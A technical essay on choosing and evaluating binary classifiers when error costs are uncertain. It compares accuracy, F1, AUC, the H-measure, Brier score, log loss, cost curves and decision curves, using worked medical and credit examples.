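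At a 1% base rate with equal error costs, m is 99. TPR/FPR is only 50 for A and 9 for B, so neither is worth using. Comparing accuracy leads to the same conclusion, since flagging nothing is 99% accurate, while A is 98.5% accurate and B is 90%. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, B is the best choice, followed by A and then flagging nothing.

Accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally costly. In the cost-loss model, this holds only if protection costs half as much as the loss it prevents. Flores and colleagues apply this to prostate cancer, where a miss may lead to death and unnecessary treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Judging a test by its accuracy would then count erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

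*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) gives accuracy a second meaning. Suppose the costs are unknown, every value of t* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the user keeps the same threshold whatever the costs are. The two errors then cost the same on average, so the model with the highest accuracy has the lowest average cost. Anyone who leaves a program's threshold at its default of 50% is ignoring their own costs in this way, though few people would plan to.

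### Two scores with a moving cost ratio

TPR − FPR, which Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts, is now usually called the Youden index. It is the height of an iso-performance line with m = 1. When m = 1, C_P/C_N = (1 − π)/π, so the index implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm at a 1% base rate, 999 times as bad at 0.1%, and just as bad when half the cases are positive. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, ranks classifiers in the same order.

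Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, calls both this choice of costs and equal costs "almost certainly inappropriate", because people choose them for convenience and not by considering how serious the errors are. The index is 0.49 for A and 0.80 for B at every base rate, but when C_P/C_N = 50, A has the lower expected cost at any base rate below 0.45%.

When m is 1, t* equals the base rate, so the base rate is the threshold that maximizes a calibrated model's Youden index. This is why the threshold that maximized the index in Rousson and Zumbrunn's heart-disease model, 0.306, was so close to the 30% death rate.

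The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (positives caught) / (positives + cases flagged)

To find the costs it implies, consider flagging one more case that has a probability p of being positive. The denominator goes up by 1 and the numerator goes up by 2p on average, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. It therefore pays to flag a case when p is above F1/2. Treating this as t* gives an implied cost ratio of

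C_P/C_N = 2/F1 − 1

F1 treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm for a model that scores 0.8, and 19 times as bad for a model that scores 0.1. This is an odd way to set costs, since the harm a missed tumour does to a patient doesn't depend on how good the model is. F1 also can't represent the view that a false alarm is worse than a miss, because the probability threshold it implies, F1/2, is never above 50%.

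At a 1% base rate, F1 is 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B. These scores imply cost ratios of 4 and 12, both below the ratio of 22 at which B becomes better. A has the higher F1 until the base rate reaches 9.3%.

The next table uses the two-normals model to show the effect of choosing the threshold that maximizes one of these scores when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Costs are per 1,000 cases, in units of one false alarm.

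| What the user maximizes | Implied C_P/C_N at 1% | Cost at 1% | Implied C_P/C_N at 0.1% | Cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 452 | 1 | 50 |
| F1 | 5 | 347 | 14 | 44 |
| Youden index | 99 | 236 | 999 | 166 |
| Expected payoff, with the true costs | 50 | 217 | 50 | 41 |

The Youden index does well at a 1% base rate only because the cost ratio it assumes there, 99, happens to be fairly close to the actual ratio of 50. At a 0.1% base rate, flagging nothing has a total cost of 50, and following the index costs more than three times as much.

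### Average precision

Average precision is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve (recall is another name for the TPR). We calculate it by lowering the threshold to each positive case in turn, noting the precision there, and averaging the results. In the ten-case example, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.625, so the average precision is 0.835. If we replace each negative with 99 copies, it falls to 0.417, while the AUC stays at 0.80.

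The two scores are more alike than they look. If we average over the same thresholds, one for each positive, then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

average precision = 1 − average of (1 − π)FPR/q

where q is the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. Because of the division by q, the same number of false alarms counts ten times as heavily at a threshold that flags 1% of cases as at one that flags 10%.

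In the ten-case ranking, moving the highest-scoring negative up two places, to the top, lowers the AUC by 0.08 and the average precision by 0.167. Moving the lowest-scoring positive down two places, to the bottom, also lowers the AUC by 0.08, but the average precision by only 0.025.

No fixed cost ratio gives the weighting that average precision uses. Average precision suits someone who works down the ranked list, stops at a randomly chosen positive, and cares what share of the cases checked were positive. Precision at that point includes no penalty for the positives further down the list.

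### Two rankers with the same AUC

Provost and Fawcett give an example with 100 cases, half of them positive. One model identifies 20 of the positives with certainty, ranks them first and orders the other 80 cases at random. A second model identifies 20 of the negatives, ranks them last and orders the rest at random.

The first model's ROC curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.4) and then runs straight to (1, 1). The second model's curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1) and then stays flat to (1, 1). The area under each curve is 0.70.

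Suppose a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 1, so m is 2. Flagging the first model's top 20 cases leaves 30 misses and costs 30. With the second model, the best policy is to flag nothing, which costs 50. If we swap the two costs, m is 1/2. Flagging the second model's top 80 cases then raises 30 false alarms and costs 30, while the best policy with the first model is to flag everything, which costs 50. The first model is better for every m above 1, and the second for every m below 1.

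The first model has the higher average precision (0.78 against 0.63) whatever the costs, but it is the better choice only for users whose m is above 1.

### Hand's objection to the AUC

No single number can show a crossing like this one. Hand's 2009 paper makes a more serious criticism, that using the AUC means evaluating different models with different error costs.

His argument starts with a user who doesn't yet know the costs but will know them by the time the classifier is in use, and will then choose the best threshold. For a calibrated model, that threshold is t*. The natural way to score the model in advance is to average its expected cost over the possible values of t*, weighted by how likely each one is. Making the two costs add up to 1 puts every value on the same scale and gives C_N = t* and C_P = 1 − t*.

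Now suppose the values of t* follow the same distribution as the model's own scores. This amounts to drawing a case at random and using its score, s, as t*. The expected cost is then

s(1 − π) × (share of negatives scoring above s) + (1 − s)π × (share of positives scoring below s)

Because the model is calibrated, a share s of the cases with score s are positive. Averaging the first term over all cases therefore gives π(1 − π) times the probability that a random negative scores above a random positive. The second term gives the same amount. That probability is 1 − AUC, so

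average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

Ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by average cost, but with each model's own scores determining the costs used to judge it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling the person with the larger number taller. How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on the problem, not on the model.

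The two rankers show how much the implied costs can differ. When calibrated, the first model gives its top 20 cases a score of 1 and the other 80 a score of 30/80, or 0.375. The second gives its top 80 a score of 0.625 and the other 20 a score of 0. When t* is 0 or 1, one kind of error costs nothing and the user can avoid the other kind, so those scores add nothing to the average. The first model's AUC therefore depends only on its cost when t* is 0.375, where a miss is 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second model's AUC depends only on its cost when t* is 0.625, where a false alarm is 1.67 times as bad as a miss. Each model costs 0.1875 per case at its own value of t*, so their AUCs are equal, but at either value the other model would cost only 0.1125.

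### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the cost over the same distribution of t* for every model. Ideally the user would supply that distribution. As a default, Hand proposes Beta(2, 2), whose density, 6t(1 − t), peaks at t* = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. He rejects a uniform distribution because it makes extreme cost ratios as likely as moderate ones. The H-measure runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one.

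Unlike the AUC, the H-measure depends on the base rate. When half the cases are positive, it is 0.26 for both rankers. When 1% are positive, it is 0.40 for the first and less than 0.001 for the second, which then produces so many false alarms that it is hardly ever worth using.

The default works poorly for rare and serious events. Beta(2, 2) puts only about 0.1% of its weight on cost ratios of 50 or more, so the H-measure gives almost no weight to the users that A and B were meant for. Hand admits that the choice is arbitrary. He advises anyone who knows more about their costs to use a different distribution and report the default as well, so that others can compare results.

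### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider a user who instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, and so flags a random share of the cases. If every value of t* is equally likely, the average cost again falls linearly as the AUC rises, but this time the distribution of costs is the same for every model.

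The ten-case example has eleven possible thresholds. Picking one at random would misclassify 36.4% of the cases on average, as it would for any other ranking of five positives and five negatives with an AUC of 0.80 and no ties. Even with a perfect ranking, the average would be 27.3%, because ten of the eleven thresholds would still misclassify at least one case.

A user who knows the costs can do better than pick the share of cases to flag at random. In *ROC Curves in Cost Space*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2013) study a rule that sets this share equal to C_P/(C_P + C_N). The average cost is still linear in the AUC, but it is lower than with random shares. They point out that working with shares also avoids a problem with working with scores. If half of a model's scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a small error in the scores can change many decisions.

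However, this rule works very badly for rare events. With C_P/C_N = 50, it flags 98% of cases. At a 1% base rate, even a perfect ranking would then cost 970 per 1,000 cases, nearly twice as much as flagging nothing. A second version of the rule accounts for the base rate by setting the average of the TPR and FPR to 1/(1 + m). With a perfect ranking, it would catch 67% of the positives with no false alarms and cost 164 per 1,000 cases. This is reasonable, though the best threshold would cost nothing.

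Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...*, concede that the AUC is coherent in some settings. If a fraud team can investigate only a fixed share of transactions, its threshold has to depend on the model's scores, and the AUC is then a coherent average over possible shares. They still object that this average weights every share equally, which would require the team to think it as likely to investigate nearly all transactions as almost none.

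Both sides are mathematically correct. Hand showed that the AUC is not a fair average for people who set the threshold by their own costs. Flach and colleagues showed that it is a fair average for people who flag a given share of cases, if every share is equally likely. Hand's result seems much more relevant to a hospital or a bank that can act on each case separately. Flach and colleagues' result applies to a team with limited time, but such a team usually knows that it will check a small share of cases, and the AUC gives most of its weight to large shares.

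### The Brier score and log loss

Two other scores, the Brier score and log loss, evaluate the model's predicted probabilities. For a case that the model gives probability p of being positive, the error under the Brier score is p² if the case is negative and (1 − p)² if it is positive. Under log loss, the error is −ln(1 − p) if the case is negative and −ln(p) if it is positive. Each score is the average error over all cases, so lower is better.

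Both are also averages of expected cost. Again let C_N = t* and C_P = 1 − t*, and suppose the user treats the model's probability p as correct and flags a case when p is above t*. Suppose also that every value of t* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A negative case causes a false alarm when t* is below p, so its average cost is the integral of t from 0 to p, or p²/2. A positive case is missed when t* is above p, so its average cost is the integral of 1 − t from p to 1, or (1 − p)²/2. Each is half the squared error of the predicted probability, so the average cost over all cases is half the Brier score.

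Flores and colleagues omit a factor of one half from their theorem, which equates the Brier score with the average cost when the two costs add up to 1. The proof in their appendix ends with twice the average cost. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get an exact equality because their two costs add up to 2. The missing factor doesn't affect any ranking of models, but anyone who used the theorem to convert a Brier score into a cost per case would get double the right answer.

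Log loss needs no such correction. It comes from weighting each value of t* by 1/(t*(1 − t*)) instead of equally. For a negative case, the integral of t/(t(1 − t)) from 0 to p is −ln(1 − p), and the same calculation for a positive case gives −ln(p). This weighting is even over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 1 to 10 count as much as ratios from 50 to 500. Under the Brier score, ratios from 1 to 10 count 23 times as much.

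Suppose one model gives a positive case a probability of 1%, and another gives it 0.1%. Their Brier scores for the case are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference in probability matters to a user who thinks a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, because that user would flag the case with the first model but not the second. If a model gives a positive case a probability of zero, its log loss is infinite.

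Both scores penalize poor calibration, which the AUC doesn't measure, because users act on the probabilities as given. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model (AUC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with a decision tree (AUC 0.67, Brier score 0.24). The naive Bayes model ranks the cases better but gives worse probabilities. The table shows each model's average cost when every value of t* is equally likely and the two costs add up to 2.

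| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At t*, trusting the model's probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By flagging a share C_P/(C_P + C_N) of cases | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree is better for users who trust the probabilities, and naive Bayes for those who use only the ranking. Naive Bayes has the lowest cost in the table, and choosing its best threshold at each cost ratio would do at least as well. Its Brier score is therefore not a reason to reject it if the user is willing to recalibrate the models.

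Averaging over all cost ratios also has a drawback, because most users can rule out many of them. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that cover only a plausible range of ratios.

### The same two classifiers under each score

At a 1% base rate, whether A or B is better depends on the score. For the probabilistic scores in the table, each flagged case is given the true share of positives among flagged cases as its probability, and each passed case the true share among passed cases. The expected cost uses C_P = 50 and C_N = 1.

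| Score | Flag nothing | A | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.5% | 90.0% | Flag nothing |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |
| Average precision | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | A |
| H-measure | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0083 | 0.0092 | A |
| Youden index | 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 | B |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.90 | B |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.039 | B |
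| Expected cost (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.15 | B |

Three of the eight scores favour the classifier with the lowest expected cost, but they aren't better in general. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, A would have the lowest expected cost, and the four scores that favour A would lead to the right choice.

### Which scores researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to list the scores each paper reported. The percentages are out of the papers that involved binary classifiers.

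| Score | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | not given | not given | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUC was the second most used metric at ICML and FAccT, after accuracy. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

These figures are approximate. Flores and colleagues checked only a handful of papers by hand. They found the counts for accuracy and the two areas to be good, but deciding whether a paper used precision and recall as scores in their own right sometimes took judgment. A more powerful model gave the same overall pattern. The survey also counts the scores that authors reported, which may not be the ones they used to choose a model, and many papers report several.

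Accuracy, the most common score outside health research, assumes equal error costs. Provost and Fawcett wrote that it was hard to imagine a real use in which the two errors matter equally. In their example, eating a poisonous mushroom is far worse than throwing away an edible one.

### When the AUC is a reasonable choice

The AUC is most useful to someone who has to compare models without knowing how anyone will use them. A research group that publishes a new way to detect tumours can't know the costs or base rates of every hospital that might adopt it. The AUC requires neither, and everyone who calculates it from the same data gets the same answer.

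The AUC ignores calibration, which can also be an advantage at this stage. A hospital with enough of its own cases can recalibrate a model's scores, but recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order can't repair a poor ranking. If one model's ROC curve is above another's throughout, its AUC is higher too. But a model with a higher AUC can still have the lower curve in places, as the two rankers show. A higher AUC is therefore a reason to look at the curves, which still need to be compared before choosing a model.

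When positives are rare, the AUC is also close to the average TPR for a team that is equally likely to flag any share of cases, from none to all. Hand notes that this average is π/2 + (1 − π)AUC, which is almost exactly the AUC at a base rate (π) of 1%. At that base rate, a model with an AUC of 0.90 would find about 90% of the positives on average. A team that knows it can check only one case in a hundred should instead compare how many positives each model puts in its top 1%.

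## How do you choose when the costs are not known?

People choosing a classifier can seldom say exactly how bad each type of error is, but they may not need to. At a 1% base rate, A is the best choice if a miss is between 2 and 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is the best choice if it is between 22 and 891 times as bad. A rough estimate of this ratio is enough unless the ratio could fall on either side of 22.

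### Where cost ratios come from

The most direct way to get a ratio is to ask for it. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so C_P/C_N is 9 and t* is 10%. The wording of the question matters because a doctor who would accept at most two biopsies per cancer has a t* of 50%, while one who would accept at most two unnecessary biopsies per cancer has a t* of 33%.

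The doctor's limit applies to the lowest-risk patient worth a biopsy, not to the average over all patients biopsied. If a clinic lowered its threshold until only one in ten of its biopsies found a cancer, its precision would equal t*, and it would do no better than a clinic that did no biopsies.

Another way is to assign a value to each outcome, as Elkan did for card payments. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of a serious side effect, which they assume is as bad as a heart attack. Giving it to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack prevents 0.10 heart attacks on average and causes 0.01 side effects, so C_P is 0.09. Giving it to anyone else only risks the side effect, so C_N is 0.01 and t* is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, C_P would be 0.19 and t* would be 5%.

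Costs can also be inferred from past decisions. Flores and colleagues cite risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% for giving women tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. These imply that failing to treat a woman who will get cancer is 59, 49 or 32 times as bad as treating one who won't. A choice between fixed classifiers implies only a range of cost ratios. A bank that uses A at a 1% base rate, when it could have used B or neither, is acting as if the ratio were between 2 and 22. But if the bank chose A for its accuracy and never thought about costs, its choice is no evidence of what the costs are.

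### Thirteen published ratios

Cantor, Sun and colleagues (1999), in *A comparison of C/B ratios from studies using receiver operating characteristic curve*, searched the medical literature for the cost/benefit ratios that researchers had used to choose a point on a ROC curve. They found only two studies that explicitly calculated one. Another 11 used what Cantor and colleagues call a "holistic estimate", an educated guess at the overall costs and benefits.

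The ratios of C_N to C_P ranged from 0.0025 for tuberculosis screening to 2.7 for restoring decayed teeth. A missed case of tuberculosis counted as 400 times as bad as a false alarm, while a missed cavity counted as about a third as bad as an unnecessary filling. The action thresholds are 0.25% for tuberculosis and 73% for teeth. At a 1% base rate, B would be the best choice under the tuberculosis ratio, and flagging nothing would be best under the tooth ratio.

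For conditions that were directly life-threatening but curable, C_N/C_P was always below 0.05, so a miss was more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Cantor and colleagues listed the ratios in order so that other researchers could estimate a ratio for a new condition by comparing it with those in the list. This should help to rule out badly wrong values, but most of the listed ratios are guesses. The list also can't settle a close choice, because knowing that a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm doesn't establish that it is more than 22 times as bad, which is where B becomes better than A.

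### Cost curves

When a range is all that anyone can supply, a graph can show which model is best in each part of it. The ROC graph is awkward for this because the required slope is hard to judge by eye. Drummond and Holte proposed cost curves in 2000 to put the slope on an axis of its own. In Drummond and Holte, in *What ROC Curves Can’t Do (and Cost Curves Can)*, the horizontal axis is the slope, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In our notation,

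x = πC_P / (πC_P + (1 − π)C_N) = 1/(1 + m)

The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by πC_P + (1 − π)C_N, which is what it would cost to get every case wrong. Dividing the cost formula by that amount gives

y = (1 − x)·FPR + x(1 − TPR)

This is the equation of a straight line, so each point on the ROC graph becomes a line on the cost graph. The line runs from the FPR at x = 0, where only false alarms matter, to the miss rate at x = 1, where only misses matter. If the two errors cost the same, x is the base rate and y is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong.

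| Policy | Height at x = 0 | Height at x = 1 | Where its line is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1 | x below 0.02 |
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 to 0.90 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 0 | x above 0.90 |

The lower envelope follows the lowest line at each x, so it shows which policy has the lowest expected cost and where to switch. It contains the same information as the ROC convex hull, but each corner of the hull becomes a segment of the envelope and each segment becomes a corner. Classifier D, which lies below the hull, has a line from 0.05 to 0.35. This line passes just above the point where the lines for A and B cross, so D never has the lowest expected cost.

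At a 1% base rate, a user who thinks C_P/C_N is between 10 and 50 only needs to look at the graph between x = 0.09 and x = 0.34. A's line is lower at the left end of that range, and B's is lower at the right end.

In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) compare a decision tree with a single-rule model on a set of Japanese credit applications. The two models' lines cross at x = 0.445, with the tree better to the left and the single rule better to the right. In the dataset, 44.5% of the applications are positive, so comparing accuracy at that base rate would show a tie and miss that each model is better for some users.

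The default policies are also easy to see on this graph. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of a published experiment that had tested ways of training decision trees at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On sonar data, one method produced trees that were useful only when x was between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios of 5 and 10 were outside that range, so at those ratios all the trees being compared were worse than a default policy. They argue that such results are easy to overlook in a table of costs.

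The vertical axis of a cost graph depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so the graph doesn't show the total cost. A user whose errors cost $1 and $50 has the same graph as one whose errors cost $1,000 and $50,000.

### Decision curves

Medical researchers more often use Vickers and Elkin's decision curve, which plots net benefit against t* and includes both default policies. Flagging nothing appears as a flat line at zero, while the curve for flagging everything starts at the base rate when t* is 0 and falls below zero once t* exceeds the base rate. The table gives points on the graph for a 1% base rate, with net benefit in true positives per 100,000 cases.

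| t* | C_P/C_N | Flag everything | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 901 | 499 | 890 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 490 | 800 |
| 2.0% | 50 | −980 | 480 | 702 |
| 4.3% | 22.3 | −3,444 | 456 | 456 |
| 9.1% | 10 | −8,900 | 401 | −90 |

At a ratio of 10, B is worse than flagging nothing, which would not be obvious from a graph of only A and B.

For a model that gives probabilities, t* sets both the threshold and how much a false alarm counts against a catch, so a researcher needs only the model's probabilities and the outcomes to draw the curve. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) argue that the most important advantage of decision curve analysis is that it doesn't require outside data on costs or preferences. But choosing a model from the graph requires some idea of t*. Vickers and colleagues argue that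 people can't use the model to make decisions anyway if they don't know whether a 40% risk is high or low.

In their prostate example, a model with an AUC of 0.79 beats biopsying every man unless t* is below 2% or 3%. They think thresholds that low are hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy. They stop the graph at 20% because they think demanding a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy would be unreasonable. The model beats both defaults over nearly all the plausible range, so the doctor and patient don't need to agree on an exact threshold.

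### Why the heights can't be averaged

Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with a type of cost curve called a Brier curve. It plots the Brier loss, which is the expected cost when the user flags cases above t* and the two error costs add up to 2. The total of 2 means that C_P is 2(1 − t*) and C_N is 2t*. Net benefit is π − (expected cost)/C_P, so

net benefit = π − (Brier loss)/(2(1 − t*))

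At a given threshold, π and 2(1 − t*) are the same for every model, so the same model is best on both graphs. For example, at a t* of 9.1%, A's Brier loss is 1,089 per 100,000 cases and B's is 1,982, so A is better on this measure too.

The two measures can disagree when averaged over several thresholds. The scaling factor 2(1 − t*) changes with t*, so they give different weights to the same differences between models. Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar problem within decision curves. Net benefit can be counted in true positives or in false alarms avoided, and this choice never changes which model is best. But in their example of deaths from heart disease, two models that looked equally good at a t* of 15% when counted in true positives were visibly different when counted in false alarms avoided. At that threshold, one true positive is worth 5.7 false alarms, so the gap is 5.7 times as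 large.

Averaging net benefit is right only if C_P is the same for everyone and people with a higher t* simply have a higher C_N. Averaging Brier loss is right only if the sum of the two costs is the same for everyone. Millard and colleagues found that neither assumption holds in general:

- Younger men may accept a prostate biopsy at a lower risk because they have more years of life to gain, which raises C_P, and fewer complications, which lowers C_N. The sum stays constant only if the two changes happen to cancel.
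- Teriparatide, a drug for osteoporosis, works better than the usual treatment but costs more. C_P is the same for both drugs only if the extra benefit exactly offsets the extra price.
- Adding statins to lifestyle advice prevents more heart disease but costs more and has more side effects. The price and side effects reduce C_P and increase C_N by the same amount, so they cancel in the sum. What remains is the benefit of preventing the disease, so the sum is constant only if statins add no benefit.

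Flores and colleagues defend the constant sum for a different situation, in which men agree on how bad it is to die of prostate cancer but disagree on how bad the side effects of treatment are. Every treated man risks those side effects, whether or not he needed the treatment, so the cost-loss model applies. Its two error costs add up to L, the loss from an untreated cancer, which is the same for all the men. This is a reasonable case for averaging Brier loss across patients with different attitudes to one treatment, but it doesn't extend to comparing treatments that differ in how well they work.

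### What recalibration can recover

Both kinds of curve can make a model look less useful than it could be, because they show the results for users who take its probabilities at face value. Millard and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases, a fifth of them positive. The negatives' scores averaged 0.4 and the positives' averaged 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.12. A user with a t* of 20% who trusts the scores will flag everything that scores 0.2 or more, including 95% of the negatives. The net benefit is then about one true positive per 100 cases.

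A score of 0.5 is equally likely for a positive and a negative, so a case with that score has a 20% chance of being positive, the same as the base rate. The user's cut-off should be at 0.5. Moving it there from 0.2 raises the net benefit to about 12 true positives per 100 cases, without changing how the model ranks the cases.

Millard and colleagues suggest adding an upper envelope to the decision curve. At each t*, the envelope gives the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the model's ROC curve can achieve. The gap between the two curves shows how much net benefit recalibration could recover. In their simulation, the gap is substantial for thresholds between about 0.1 and 0.6.

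The envelope also shows how much recalibration can help. If another model's curve is above this model's envelope at the user's t*, recalibrating this model won't be enough to match it. The envelope is somewhat optimistic, because the best cut-off is chosen and scored on the same cases.

This matters when the model that ranks cases better gives worse probabilities. An example in *Decision curve analysis* compares two models that predict which men will have prostate cancer, one with an AUC of 0.67 but somewhat miscalibrated, and the other with an AUC of 0.61. A decision curve can show which model is more useful as it stands, and the envelope can show whether recalibration would change the answer.

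### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it averages over every t* from 0 to 1. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that this makes it a bad way to choose a medical test. In their hypothetical example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in one of every five patients having surgery. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm.

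The table compares two tests and the default policies. The last column is the score that Flores and colleagues proposed in reply.

| | TPR | FPR | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at t* = 5% | Net benefit at t* = 20% | Brier score for t* from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Sensitive test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
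| Flag everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The specific test gets a better ordinary Brier score than the sensitive test, and so does flagging no one. But at a t* of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive test is much better. Assel and colleagues attribute the Brier score's ranking to the base rate. Most patients don't have the disease, so a test that rarely raises a false alarm scores well.

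Flores and colleagues interpret the same result as a problem with the range of costs. The sensitive test's TPR and FPR are both 0.45 higher, so the two tests are equally good when m is 1. With four negatives per positive, an m of 1 corresponds to a cost ratio of 4, or a t* of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that threshold and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score weights every t* equally, so it puts 80% of its weight on thresholds above 20%, although no user in the surgical example has a threshold that high.

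Their solution is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b. Any probability below a becomes a, and any above b becomes b. This loses nothing that matters to these users, because every one of them would pass a case below a and flag a case above b. The integrals are the same as for the ordinary Brier score, except that t* runs from a to b instead of from 0 to 1. If c is the adjusted probability and the two costs add up to 1, they give

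negative case: (c² − a²)/2

positive case: ((1 − c)² − (1 − b)²)/2

Averaging over all cases and dividing by b − a gives the average cost. The figures in the table are twice that average, which doesn't affect the ranking. Flores and colleagues derive a version of log loss in the same way.

For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the new score ranks the sensitive test first. Its ranking of all eight tests, models and defaults in Assel and colleagues' study is almost the same as the ranking by net benefit at 5%. The one exception is flagging everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. The four probability models in this replication are somewhat doubtful, because the one labelled "well calibrated" has a worse ordinary Brier score than one labelled as underestimating risk (0.17 against 0.15). That shouldn't happen when both rank the cases equally well. The results for the two tests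 agree with the original study.

Assel and colleagues still accept the Brier score as a general measure of how good a set of predictions is, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) takes a similar position and advises adding a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. He repeats an example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. Predicting 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.100, and predicting 25% gives 0.1125. The first prediction is closer to the truth, but a doctor with a t* of 5% would make the right decision only with the second.

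Flores and colleagues' score addresses the objection about implausible costs, but someone has to state the range of thresholds. They suggest asking which thresholds are so low that the harm of acting outweighs any realistic benefit, and which are so high that no patient would insist on that much certainty. A decision curve requires the same judgment. If one model is best throughout the range, the decision curve is enough. The average is useful when the curves cross inside the range, which is also when its assumptions about costs matter most.

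### Four models of breast cancer risk

Flores and colleagues tested their scores on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, using tamoxifen thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They compared two logistic regressions, one of which used breast density, with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one version to use an internal threshold of 2% during training.

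| | Logistic, without density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has the worst log loss of the four over all thresholds but the best over the range that doctors use, where its loss is about 20% lower than the others'. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits of the range don't alter this ranking.

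The table leaves out the default policies, such as giving every woman tamoxifen. That policy would have no misses, and each woman who would not get cancer would add ln(0.9834/0.97), or 0.0137, to the total loss. Its range-limited log loss is therefore at most 0.0137, which is better than three of the four models. The modified model improves on it by no more than about 10%.

A calibrated model can't do worse than treating everyone, since it leaves untreated only the women whose risk is too low to justify treatment. The three models that do worse must therefore be poorly calibrated for this range. Recalibrating them might remove the modified model's lead, and the logistic model with breast density already ranks the women slightly better. The example shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence for using the modified model.

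### A or B, if the ratio is between 10 and 50

Suppose a team with a 1% base rate believes that a miss is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The range includes 22, so neither A nor B is best throughout. The team can first ask whether it would accept 22 more false alarms to catch one more positive, which it can answer without knowing the exact ratio.

If it can't answer, it could compare how much it might regret each choice. Regret is the extra cost of the chosen classifier over the best one, once the true ratio is known. With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, these are the totals per 100,000 cases:

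| C_P/C_N | Cost of A | Cost of B | Regret from choosing A | Regret from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,990 | 10,900 | 0 | 4,910 |
| 22.3 | 12,128 | 12,128 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 25,990 | 14,900 | 11,090 | 0 |

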